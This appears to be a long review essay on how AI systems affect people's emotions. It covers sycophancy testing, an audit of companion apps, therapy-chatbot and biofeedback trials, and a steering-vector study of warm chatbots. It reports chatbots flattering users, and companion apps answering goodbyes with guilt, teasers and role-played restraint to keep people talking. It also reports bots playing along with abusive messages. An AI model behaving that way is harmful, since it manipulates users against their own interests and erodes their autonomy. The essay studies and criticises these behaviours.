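OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a launch even when users like the model. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, reports that sycophantic replies in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Early measurements of real use showed drops of 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

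OpenAI also began testing for emotional harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health, and describes an update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

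Flattery remains more common in personal matters. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

These tests and classifiers score what a model says, and a model could do well on them without doing its users any lasting good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about how long people spend using ChatGPT than about whether they get done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. But the Stanford experiment suggests that people also return to things that flatter them, so return rates need to be paired with another measure.

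### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Time spent matters more directly to companion chatbot companies, since many depend on subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave. Users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of very long conversations.

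They then tested six popular apps, sending 200 goodbyes to each from simulated users. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote four chatty messages, the app replied to each, and the simulated user then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two people classified the app's reply to the goodbye, looking for tactics such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint.

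| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% covers the first five apps and leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

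Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave, but it is one app and differs from the others in several ways, so it doesn't show that a company's legal form or mission makes the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, for instance, the testers talked to popular characters, some of which may be clingy because someone wrote them that way. The audit also doesn't show that any company planned these replies. Training on what keeps people talking could produce them unintentionally, as training on ratings can produce flattery.

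De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

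| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "One more thing" before the user goes | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

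The paper's largest reported increase, up to 14 times, is partly so large because hardly anyone stayed after an ordinary farewell. The best tactic kept people chatting for about 80 seconds longer. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The promise of "one more thing" made people curious, and several other replies worked partly by making them angry, so that they wrote back to object. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, that promise raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

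Many people also stayed to be polite. In conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, users repeated that they wanted to leave in three-quarters of cases and gave a courteous or softened reply in 43%. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. A user may, for example, reassure a chatbot that it has been good company.

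Market pressure probably won't remove the most effective tactic, which is to keep users from leaving with a teaser. Participants were more inclined to quit an app if its chatbot pleaded with users or tried to restrain them, but a teaser had no such effect. However, the participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot, and nobody measured whether they would have come back the next day. Guilt in particular may work better on someone who has been attached to a chatbot for a year.

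### Chatbots that mirror the user's mood

Some chatbots seem to follow the user's mood rather than steer toward a fixed emotional target. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted conversations from more than 30,000 screenshots that users of companion chatbots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A program scored every message for eight emotions, including anger, sadness and joy. For each emotion, when a user's message scored higher, the chatbot's next message usually did too.

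Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots mirror and amplify users' feelings. Their evidence for mirroring is good, but their evidence for amplification is weaker. For each point that a user's anger rose, the chatbot's rose by only 0.11, and even for joy the figure was 0.33, so the chatbots mirrored feelings at reduced strength. They also expressed less anger and disgust than users overall. The evidence offered for amplification is that chatbots became more emotional than their own average after a user's outburst, but mirroring alone would produce that result. To show amplification, the study would need to find that users' feelings grew stronger as a result, and the screenshots, which typically contain about five messages, are too short for that.

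The chatbots' responses to abuse were more worrying. They played along with roughly 60% to 70% of violent or sexual messages and about 45% of harassment, and rarely refused. These figures are rough, because the program that sorted the replies agreed with human judges only 61% of the time. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since Reddit users tend to post their strangest conversations, and the chatbots were much older than today's.

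But even a faint echo could prolong a bad mood. Suppose that each hour a chatbot pushes the user's mood further from her usual level, by a fifth of its current distance from that level. In the loop equation, the share of that distance that survives each hour rises from f to f + 0.2. If bad news lowers her mood by 20 points, she would normally be 2.5 points below her usual level three hours later. With the echo, she would be nearly 7 points below. It is not known whether real chatbots affect people this strongly, and being understood may itself be a relief, which would counteract the echo.

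### The Facebook experiment

Software was already changing what people wrote, and perhaps what they felt, before chatbots became popular. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and another saw fewer that contained negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, counted the emotional words these users wrote and published the results in 2014.

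People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, while those who saw fewer negative posts shifted in the opposite direction. The largest effects were about 0.02 of a standard deviation, or roughly one word in a thousand. Kramer and his co-authors noted that at Facebook's size this could still alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But they measured only words, and someone whose friends all sound gloomy may keep good news to herself without feeling any worse.

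The dispute over consent drew more attention than the result. Facebook relied on the data policy users accept when they sign up, and neither asked participants for consent nor told them afterwards. Cornell University's ethics board did not review the experiment because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully respected informed consent and participants' right to opt out. Defenders replied that Facebook changed its feeds all the time to increase use, and that it seemed odd to object only when the company published what it had learned. But that reply also supports the critics, since it means that Facebook routinely experimented on users' feeds without telling them.

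### An employer's idea of a composed worker

In service jobs, the employer often sets a target emotional state for workers who have little say in it. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who studied flight attendants in the early 1980s, used the term emotional labour for producing the feeling an employer wants, or the appearance of it, for a wage. She distinguished surface acting (faking the expression) from deep acting (trying to feel what the job requires).

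*Artificial Intelligence for Emotion Regulation at Work* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes several uses for AI. Software could coach shop staff through complaints, suggest to call-centre workers how to calm a caller, or offer them relaxing material after a stressful call. It could also soften an angry customer's voice before the worker hears it. No trial results support these proposals.

The best available evidence comes from research on workers that did not involve AI. In 2011, Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe combined nearly three decades of studies and found that surface acting (faking an emotion) was associated with poorer well-being, whereas deep acting (trying to feel it) mostly was not. Most of the studies were correlational, so unhappiness may lead workers to fake more. But the pattern fits Gross's experiment with an amputation film, where hiding disgust added strain without reducing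 the disgust. Software that scored call-centre workers on how composed they sounded would reward this kind of hiding.

Softening the caller's voice, by contrast, changes the situation without asking anything more of the worker. A few minutes' break after an abusive call would do the same, and needs no AI. But an employer that sees composed staff may decide that they can take more abusive calls, and then the worker gains little from either change. Lee and colleagues hope to reduce stress and burnout as well as raise productivity. If a company measures only productivity, it will tend to get composed workers whether or not they are less stressed.

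### Whether emotion-aware systems can manipulate choice

Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, argues that accurate emotion recognition would threaten people's autonomy. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
2. Emotions influence how people deliberate about what to do.
3. So AI systems can interfere with that deliberation.
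4. The ability to deliberate in this way is what justifies calling people autonomous.
5. So AI systems can restrict people's autonomy.

Her example is a social media feed whose task is to increase screen time. It learns that one user stays longer when angry and which articles make him angry, then shows him those articles. He still decides what to read and post, but the feed steers him toward anger for a purpose he doesn't know about, and he might have objected if asked.

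The second premise is hard to deny. Some philosophers and psychologists think moral judgments are largely emotions, with reasons added afterwards, and others think emotions alert people to what they value. Farina points out that on either view, changing someone's emotions affects their decisions.

The argument depends more on the first premise, which already contains the word "manipulate". Affecting a person's deliberation doesn't always restrict it. If the employee is too panicked to think, calming her improves her deliberation, and Farina accepts that such uses can be good. Her account of manipulation, which she takes from the philosopher Michael Klenk, therefore has to distinguish these uses from manipulative ones. It holds that a person is manipulated when an injustice gives them feelings or beliefs they would not otherwise have had, typically because they can't see the influencer's reasons.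 By this definition, Iago's lies to Othello are manipulation, but inviting a friend on a run is not if she has said that she wants to run more.

On Klenk's account, manipulation can also result from carelessness, without anyone intending it. The GPT-4o update fits this description well. Users who felt newly sure of themselves could not know that a change in reward weights had led to the praise, and OpenAI did not know it at first either.

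Farina considers the objection that people remain free as long as nobody forces them. She answers with classic experiments on how situations shape behaviour, including Milgram's on obedience and the Stanford prison study. Later archival research weakens this support by showing that the experimenters in the prison study had coached the guards. De Freitas and colleagues provide better support. A single sentence changed what their participants did, even though nobody forced them to stay and they had a prominent button for leaving.

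The same experiment casts doubt on the claim that the danger comes from emotion recognition, because the chatbot needed only to recognise a goodbye and did not estimate anyone's feelings. A feed can likewise learn from a man's clicks that certain articles keep him scrolling, without representing his anger. Emotion recognition adds to the danger only if it predicts his behaviour better than his past clicks do, and Farina's hypothetical example doesn't show whether it does.

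Even weak emotion recognition could be enough for a company with the wrong target. The errors that ruin a distress alarm would matter much less in a feed, where a wrong guess only means that somebody ignores an article. A small gain across millions of people is also worth money.

People also regularly shape their own feelings by arranging music, lighting, clothes and familiar objects around themselves, as Krueger and Osler describe in *Engineering affect*. These surroundings work because people trust them and can let them act in the background. The internet offers the same help, but it also involves companies and algorithms that users may neither understand nor control. A room that dims its own lights when a watch detects stress, as in Affective Agent, could resemble either case, depending on whether the wearer chose the target state and can change it.

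If influence is manipulative because its purpose is hidden, telling users the target state should help, and would at least let them refuse. But in the last of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, including the "one more thing" tactic that had kept people longest. Those readers were not the people who had stayed, so the experiment doesn't show whether recognizing the tactic would have helped the people who stayed to leave.

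## Which interventions improve how people feel

Researchers have tried to improve how people feel with screens that show heart rate, wristbands that tap out a slow pulse, stress alerts and therapy chatbots. Some of these methods have the user practise a skill, such as slow breathing, and others are meant to change the feeling while the user does something else.

How effective an intervention appears depends heavily on what the comparison group receives. Comparing users with people on a waiting list accounts for natural recovery, but not for improvement that comes from expecting a new gadget to help. An active control, which gives the comparison group something plausible to use, partly accounts for both. It also matters whether researchers test people after taking the system away, since an improvement in mood may not last without it.

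None of the studies below tested a system that sensed and changed people's feelings all day without their help. The closest example is a stress alert sent without the user asking for it, but the user still has to do the exercise.

### Learning to slow the heart

Biofeedback shows people a signal from their own body so that they can learn to control it. *Learned Cardiac Control with Heart Rate Biofeedback Transfers to Emotional Reactions* (Peira, Pourtois and Fredrikson, 2013) tested whether people keep that control when the signal is removed. Twenty students at Ghent University first looked at ten upsetting pictures for 15 seconds each, handling their emotions as they normally would. They then practised for 60 short rounds without pictures, watching a screen that turned greener as their heart slowed and redder as it sped up. In half the rounds they tried to lower their heart rate by any means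 except holding their breath, and in the other half they only monitored it. Finally, they looked at ten new upsetting pictures without the heart rate display, using whatever had worked in practice.

During the last set of pictures, the students' heart rates fell by an average of 7.1 beats per minute, compared with 3.6 before the training. Those who had improved most during practice also tended to improve most with the pictures (correlation 0.52). But the students' ratings of how pleasant and how stirred up they felt did not change significantly, and without the screen they couldn't tell how well they were controlling their heart rates.

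This is one of the few experiments that tested people without the device, though only minutes after the training. It had no separate control group, and the students were asked to slow their hearts during the later pictures but not the first set, which could explain part of the difference. The link with progress in practice suggests that the training mattered too, unless some students were better at slowing their breathing throughout.

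Anxiety also fell during a longer, eight-week programme described in *A Survey on Wearable Sensors for Mental Health Monitoring*. Patients wore a device on the chest that vibrated to pace their breathing, and their anxiety scores fell by three points on a scale that runs to six. However, they also had remote stress-management support, and the survey reports no comparison group. *Exploring the Frontiers of Technology in Forensic Psychiatric Youth Care* (Kip, Scholten and Meynen, 2025) cites a review in which most studies of biofeedback wearables reported a benefit for stress, but there were too few studies to show whether the devices help psychiatric patients.

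### Breathing guidance that adapts to the user's face

Much biofeedback trains slow breathing. Heart rate rises and falls with each breath, and this swing is widest at a breathing rate that differs between people, usually 4.5 to 6 breaths a minute. Most breathing apps set a fixed pace, which some people may find uncomfortably slow. *Technical validation of a multimodal emotion-adaptive biofeedback system for autonomic regulation* (Srinivasan, Kumar and Sundaram, 2026) describes a system that slows the pace gradually and eases off when the user looks stressed.

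Sensors on the body measure breathing, heartbeat and sweating, while a webcam feeds a program that assigns probabilities to seven facial expressions. The system then calculates

stress index = P(anger, fear, sadness or disgust) − P(happy or neutral)

If the program gives 0.2 to the unpleasant expressions and 0.7 to the calm ones, the index is −0.5 and the guide keeps slowing the pace. If the user then frowns and the figures change to 0.6 and 0.3, the index rises to 0.3. If that is above a preset threshold, the guide slows down less quickly or speeds up a little. The guide makes large adjustments first and small ones later, and saves the final pace for future sessions.

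This seems a sensible way to use an unreliable estimate. The program missed about a quarter of stressed faces and flagged nearly a third of calm ones as stressed, but a false alarm only delays the slowing. It is unknown whether the adaptive pace makes anyone feel better. To check that the equipment worked, one healthy 26-year-old man used the system for a single 20-minute session, with no comparison or follow-up.

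### A false heartbeat on the wrist

Some devices require no effort from the user, who feels or hears a heartbeat while doing something else. Sun, Lu and colleagues reviewed 25 such experiments with 1,364 people in *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (2023), and rated only four as good quality. In 17 of the 25, the signal was not based on the person's real state. In an early one, Valins played men sounds that he said were their own heartbeats while they looked at pictures of half-dressed women. The men reported the most desire when the supposed heartbeat sped up.

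Later researchers used slow heartbeats to calm people. Costa and colleagues built EmotionCheck, a device that vibrates on the wrist, and Azevedo and colleagues tested a similar one. *BoostMeUp* used a smartwatch. *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* (Zhao, Arora and colleagues, 2024) moved the research from the laboratory to people's homes, where participants who drink at risky levels poured and sniffed a drink.

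| Experiment | People and task | Vibration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionCheck | 67 students with a presentation to give | 60 beats a minute, described as their own heartbeat | Less anxiety than with no vibration or with their real heartbeat |
| Azevedo and colleagues | 52 people preparing a speech | 20% slower than their resting heart rate | Less anxiety and sweating than with no vibration |
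| *BoostMeUp* | 72 people taking maths tests under pressure | Slow or fast | Slow vibration lowered anxiety and improved scores; fast vibration did the opposite |
| Zhao and colleagues | 26 risky drinkers with a drink in front of them | 30% slower than their current heart rate | Less craving than with no vibration, but no difference in anxiety |

EmotionCheck and BoostMeUp have the better comparisons because other participants in those studies also felt a vibration. The drinking study found no effect on anxiety, but this means little because the alcohol hadn't made people anxious. Each experiment lasted a single session, and none tested people after the vibration had stopped for good.

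Researchers disagree about why a slow pulse might calm people. One explanation is that people judge their feelings partly by what they think their heart is doing. In an early experiment by Stern and colleagues, fast and slow sounds affected men's ratings differently only when the men believed they were hearing their own hearts or had been told to listen closely. Zhao and colleagues instead favour entrainment, in which the body's rhythm drifts towards an outside one. They describe a double-blind experiment in which slow vibration still reduced anxiety, even though the researchers had told wearers only that it might or might not match their heartbeat. In their own study, Zhao and colleagues told participants that the tapping helped the watch take readings.

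Whether the effect comes from entrainment or a false belief matters for consent, because a company could tell users exactly what an entrainment product does but would have to keep misleading them if the product relied on a false belief. These experiments don't settle which it is, partly because people may mistake a heartbeat-like tap for their own pulse even when no one suggests it. They also don't show whether the effect would last through months of wear.

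Hearing one's real heart rate has had mixed effects on fear and anxiety. In a virtual fire, people who heard a heartbeat driven by their own pulse became more anxious than people who only saw a bar showing their character's health. Telch and colleagues had 54 students with a fear of enclosed spaces spend half an hour in a small chamber. In this study, the students who heard tones that followed their real heart rate were less afraid afterwards than those who heard steady tones or nothing. Perhaps hearing themselves calm down helped.

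Borkovec and colleagues tested whether false heartbeat sounds affect people after the sounds stop. Sixty students with a fear of public speaking gave three speeches and heard the sounds only during the second. The sounds made no difference at the time, but in the third speech, students who had heard a slowing or steady heartbeat were less anxious than those who had heard one speeding up. This doesn't show that a slowing or steady heartbeat is better than silence.

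### Prompts triggered by signs of stress

With just-in-time prompts, the system selects the moment, but the user still has to do something about the feeling. Kip and colleagues describe Sense-IT, a smartwatch app that notifies wearers when their heart rate rises and suggests, for example, that they notice their breathing. In a study of 25 forensic psychiatric patients, whose offences are at least partly linked to a mental disorder, some felt the app helped and others did not. Kip and colleagues mention no control group.

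*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a four-week workplace study that made a more useful comparison, between prompts timed by sensors and prompts sent on a schedule. People completed more stress exercises with the sensor-timed prompts, but their stress did not fall significantly more. Better timing seems to have helped people start the exercises without making the exercises work better. Neither this summary nor the account of Sense-IT mentions a test after the prompts stopped.

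In another study that Shimgekar and colleagues cite, researchers described their own experience combining a wearable's stress alerts with chatbots. Only a fraction of the alerts warranted any intervention.

### MEM-STRESS

Shimgekar and colleagues used sensors differently, to influence what a chatbot talks about. Their system, MEM-STRESS, takes data from an Oura ring and condenses it in three layers:

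- An archive stores about 160 measurements a day, covering sleep, heart rate, activity, breathing and recovery. The chatbot never reads it directly.
- A set of rules compares the previous day with the user's own average and describes each change in words. If someone who usually sleeps seven hours has slept five and a half, it records a fall of 21%. Changes under 5% count as stable.
- A language model combines these changes with a summary of past chats and writes a cautious account of what they might mean, without diagnosing anything.

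The chatbot receives the descriptions and the written account before each conversation. It talks with the user about something stressful and then recommends a skill from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches ways to tolerate distress, manage emotions and deal with other people. If the user's heart rate is up, it might suggest calming the body with cold water and paced breathing. The chatbot is instructed to believe the user when the ring's data conflict with what the user says.

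Sixty adults from a university community used one of two chatbots every other day for four weeks. Thirty used MEM-STRESS. The other 30 used an active control, which had the same language model and list of skills and remembered earlier conversations, but had no ring data. A questionnaire scored from 0 to 40 measured perceived stress.

| | At the start | After 12 sessions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
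| Chatbot with ring data | 23.9 | 20.5 | −14.2% |
| Chatbot without ring data | 22.4 | 21.6 | −3.6% |

Stress fell by an estimated 2.3 points more with the ring data, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Plausible values ranged from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less. With 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

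Other features of the study could have produced the gap. Shimgekar and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random. Participants answered one of two flyers, one of which offered a chance to try a smart ring, so the groups may have differed from the start. The ring group also began with higher stress scores, which tend to fall on their own, and only that group got a new device to wear. Nobody followed up with participants after the study, so it is unknown how long any benefit lasted.

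A single conversation with either chatbot seemed to help. At the start of the study, pleasantness ratings rose by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale in the group without ring data and 0.5 points in the group with it. But participants gave their first rating just after recalling something stressful, so their mood would probably have improved somewhat without any chatbot.

The ring data made the chatbot seem more personal. In the final questionnaire, 44.4% of the ring group praised its tailored responses, compared with 14.3% of the other group. But the ring group rated its recommendations no higher, and nearly half reported problems with the sensor or tracking. The chatbot told one person they had slept badly, although they had slept well and had a good sleep score. The ring group also wrote less. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the memory for some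 of the reflecting they would otherwise have done themselves.

### A well-being app for students

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, ran a larger and properly randomised trial of Flourish, the app that used no manipulative goodbyes in the audit of companion apps. Users report how they feel, talk to a chatbot called Sunnie, and get a suggested activity, such as writing down good things that happened or paying someone a compliment. The app rewards them with badges and streaks and sends a weekly report on their moods. This is a loop, but the activities it suggests mostly take place away from the phone.

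The trial enrolled 486 undergraduates at three American institutions for six weeks in autumn 2024. The control condition was weak because those students were on a waiting list and had only the usual campus support. Students with the app were supposed to use it at least twice a week and used it on about three and a half days a week.

By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive affect than those without it. The groups' averages differed by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33), which is between what researchers usually call a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). The difference came mainly from calm, which rose in the app group, and from general well-being, which declined in the control group but not in the app group. Vigour did not change significantly.

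The app group did not improve on negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress relative to the control group. One reason may be that most of these students weren't unwell to begin with. The app group did better on loneliness, belonging and resilience, but those differences were small and only just statistically significant.

The trial can't show whether the app did more than any pleasant new activity would have, and nobody tested the students after they stopped using it. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company, owns shares in it, and led the audit in which Flourish came out best. The researchers who ran recruitment and data collection at the three sites reported no conflicts.

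### Therapy chatbots

Therabot produced the most striking results of any generative chatbot. Its developers at Dartmouth College trained it on expert-written dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports a 2025 trial of Therabot in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and the rest went on a waiting list.

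Among users of the Therabot chatbot, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31% and concerns linked to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Those figures overstate the chatbot's effect because people on the waiting list also improved. After four weeks, depression scores had dropped by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The trial's published effect sizes compare the two groups and are still large, at about 0.6 to 0.9.

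The benefit was still present at eight weeks. But Heinz and colleagues let participants keep using the chatbot for the last four weeks and only stopped the reminders, so this isn't evidence that the benefit lasts after people stop using it. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis without clinicians overseeing them.

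Later trials with active controls have had less impressive results. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared Limbic Care, an app made by their employer, with a digital workbook containing the same CBT material. They randomised 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Over six weeks people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

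Participants who chose the app's guided therapy sessions saw a larger drop in anxiety, but people ready to work through a session may do better with any method. The results cover only the six weeks in which people had the app or the workbook.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT in a smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to three groups. One group had structured sessions with the therapy chatbot, ChatMind, which helps people find small steps towards a solution. Another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third only filled in questionnaires.

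After three weeks, depression scores on the main scale had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The groups did not differ significantly on a second depression scale, or in anxiety or well-being. The two chatbots did about equally well, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between them. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, and there was no later follow-up.

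In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 people and found similar results, with an effect size of 0.40 for depression and almost no effect on anxiety (0.03). The comparison groups received books, ordinary care or a place on a waiting list. Eight of the ten chatbots selected replies from prepared material, so these results may not apply to chatbots that generate their own replies.

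Only four of the ten trials followed people up after the programme ended, and they did so at such different times that Yuan and colleagues did not pool the results. In the most encouraging of the four, He and colleagues in China gave students with symptoms of depression a week of either CBT exercises with a generative chatbot or an e-book, which served as an active control, and followed them up a month later. Yuan and colleagues report that the chatbot did better than the book in the short and long term. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of a mental health chatbot for ten weeks, but without a control group, so natural recovery could explain any improvement.

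### Teaching a skill or changing the feeling

A method that teaches users to manage their moods can have the same effect, while in use, as one that manages their moods for them. In an invented example, bad news lowers the employee's mood by 20 points, and she normally recovers half of any drop each hour. Either training or a device that pushes her mood back towards its usual level could raise that hourly recovery to 70%. The difference would appear only when the training or the device stopped.

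| | Points below her usual level after two hours, during use | The same, after a later setback without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training she has learned from | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A device that pushes her mood | 1.8 | 5 |

Most of the trials measured only what happens during use, so their results can't show whether people learned a skill or the device changed the feeling for them. No published trial appears to have compared the two directly by randomly assigning people to learn a skill or to have a device change the feeling, and then testing everyone without help.

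Two trials come close to comparing comfort with skills training, but they suggest different answers. Limbic Care offered comforting conversation on top of the CBT exercises in the workbook, and symptoms fell no further than with the workbook alone, which suggests that the comfort added little. In the ChatMind trial, structured therapy sessions did no better than open conversation with ChatGPT, which suggests that the structure added little. Both kinds of help may work equally well over a few weeks, or people may benefit mainly from setting aside time for a problem, which a workbook and a chatbot both encourage.

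Accurate heartbeat feedback may be less soothing at first but more useful for learning that fear subsides. While people wore EmotionCheck, a false slow pulse calmed them more than their real one did. In the study of enclosed spaces, real heart-rate feedback did better than steady tones once the exercise was over. This trade-off is only a guess, because the two experiments used different people, tasks and signals.

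The evidence that benefits last without the device is better for learned skills than for devices that change feelings directly, but it is thin. Peira and colleagues' students kept control of their heart rates for a few minutes but felt no better. The Chinese students' improvement is more persuasive because it concerned depression and the follow-up came a month after a one-week course. Neither study included a group whose feelings a device had changed directly. Researchers could compare the two approaches with equipment already on sale. They could train half the participants in slow breathing, give the other half a slow pulse on the wrist for the same few weeks, and then ask everyone to prepare a speech without the equipment.

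## What daily use does to mood, wanting and well-being

Most trials of wearables and therapy chatbots measured whether people felt better, not whether they came to want the system more. Wanting it more also matters when people use something every day, because they can keep using a product long after it has stopped doing much for them. Two month-long randomised trials from 2025 measured both outcomes. They tested AI chatbots in short daily conversations, and neither chatbot monitored people's feelings between conversations or decided on its own when to step in. Their results are therefore an analogy for continuous management, though a closer one than medication or parenting.

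### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. People usually want what they like. They return to a restaurant they enjoy and stop going if it starts to bore them. But they can also want something without liking it much. A long-term smoker may crave cigarettes he barely enjoys, and plenty of people check their phones more often than they find anything worth seeing.

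Dependence on a system means continuing to want or need it out of proportion to the enjoyment or benefit it gives. In severe cases, people keep doing something that is ruining their health or finances. More often, the habit just takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when people talk regularly to a friendly chatbot. The study recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to a version of the AI model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

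The versions differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how far they invited a social bond through simulated emotion, talk about themselves and signs of personal investment in the user. A written instruction to be warm or distant would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers trained one more list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided one. Partway through the model's processing, they then computed

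steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

A positive λ (lambda) made the replies warmer and more personal, and a negative one made them colder and more formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised the topic (personal matters such as health and relationships, or debates about British policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered questions again.

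These strengths cover the behaviour of ordinary chatbots. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as a model at λ = 0.28. Newer models may be more or less relationship-seeking.

The steering vector also changed how much the model flattered people. On tests of sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants experienced. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with people.

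### What changed over the month

The table compares the average of the two warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the average of the two cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1). Differences are in points on 100-point scales, except for the two health measures, which are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
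| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

After one conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but after the twentieth the gap was four points. About half of that change came from higher ratings of the cold versions. A company that trained a model on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people keep enjoying warmth.

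The mood benefit shrank as well. Only the participants who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after each conversation. Their mood after talking to a warm version fell by 0.12 points per session. The decline for the cold versions was 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If both trends were linear, the warm versions' advantage roughly halved, from about 3.3 points to 1.8.

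Meanwhile, people grew sadder about the conversations ending, by 1.9 points a week on average and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so it looks more like sadness at a goodbye than a steadily growing craving. Their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the warm versions. In a good friendship the novelty also wears off, but people usually come to feel better understood.

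People found the model most engaging, felt most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future when its warmth was moderate (λ = 0.5). At λ = 1 they liked it less, perhaps because a chatbot that displays strong emotion or claims to have lived a life puts people off. The median 2025 model was closer to λ = 0.5 than to any other setting in the trial.

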